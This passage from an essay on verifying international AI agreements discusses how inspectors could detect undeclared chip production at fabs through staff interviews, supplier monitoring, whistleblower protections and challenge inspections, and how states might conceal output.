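The jobs matter because random sampling works badly when few people know a revealing fact. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 workers know a figure that contradicts the declaration, and inspectors interview 100 people at random. They have about a 13 percent chance of missing all 40. If only five people know it, the chance of missing all five rises to 77 percent. Software that planned production and analysed yields could reduce the number to about five, and those people might all belong to the small informed group.

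The state could also show employees false figures that match what they know. It might show inspectors a declaration of 2,900 wafers and the planner a different file with 5,800, but the hash would reveal that the files differed. It would do better to run the secret half of production under a second product code and declare it as network switches. Every planner would then confirm the number for their own code. Inspectors would have to ask test and packaging engineers what the product was, and the deception would depend on whether those engineers believed the cover story.

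None of these checks would work at an undeclared fab until the verifier learned where it was. Baker suggests monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, to look for undeclared purchases of materials and chipmaking machines. A delivery driver or a supplier's accountant might be able to help, since either could know that a plant was receiving such goods without knowing what it made. Baker would also monitor declared fabs' purchases and check the buildings against their designs, in case a secret room contained undeclared machines.

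### What treaty proposals provide

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the methods for monitoring chip plants to an unwritten annex. Its interview provisions are for AI researchers. Scher and colleagues say that states willing to accept the cost could extend personnel monitoring to chip engineers, but suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper. They count about 900,000 employees at the main AI hardware companies, although only a few thousand researchers may be crucial.

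The draft treaty covers whistleblowers in more detail, protecting employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, including concealed chips and false declarations. Confidentiality agreements could not bar such reports, and retaliation would itself violate the treaty. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit. Scher and colleagues leave out financial rewards, which they think some states might see as paying citizens to betray their country.

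The draft is less clear about whether it protects someone who reveals a violation by accident. An engineer who told inspectors the true yield, without realising that it contradicted a declaration, might not count as a whistleblower but could face the same punishment. Few people would answer questions freely after seeing a colleague punished for doing so.

If a report were credible, a member state could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the executive council's call for the inspection. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

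The weak point is that the council, initially the United States and China, must agree unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own fabs. Scher and colleagues based the idea on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but according to Scher, no country has yet requested one.

*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight other proposals in July 2026. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Five include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. The paper describes whistleblowers and interviews as ways to find hidden AI facilities, and does not discuss using them to check a fab's declared output.

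Inspectors would also need to know what to ask. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that chip manufacturing is so complex that inspectors without highly specialised expertise may miss violations. It adds that a whistleblower can direct them to evidence they would otherwise overlook. A former yield engineer, unlike a diplomat, would probably think to compare the AI chip with the phone processor.

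Scher's June 2026 catalogue of 28 methods for verifying restrictions on AI research discusses interviews with staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. An interviewee's own government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would also make it harder for the interviewee to speak freely. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety.

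Scher cites the rewards offered by the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A large enough reward might persuade an engineer with vague doubts to look for evidence. It could also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators have independently confirmed the report.

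Scher also proposes that organisations regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned research is under way. A secretive fab could easily pass a similar test, because five engineers who believed the cover story would sign in good faith. The test would be much harder to pass if a planner had to confirm the wafer starts, a test engineer the yield, and a packaging engineer the memory used.
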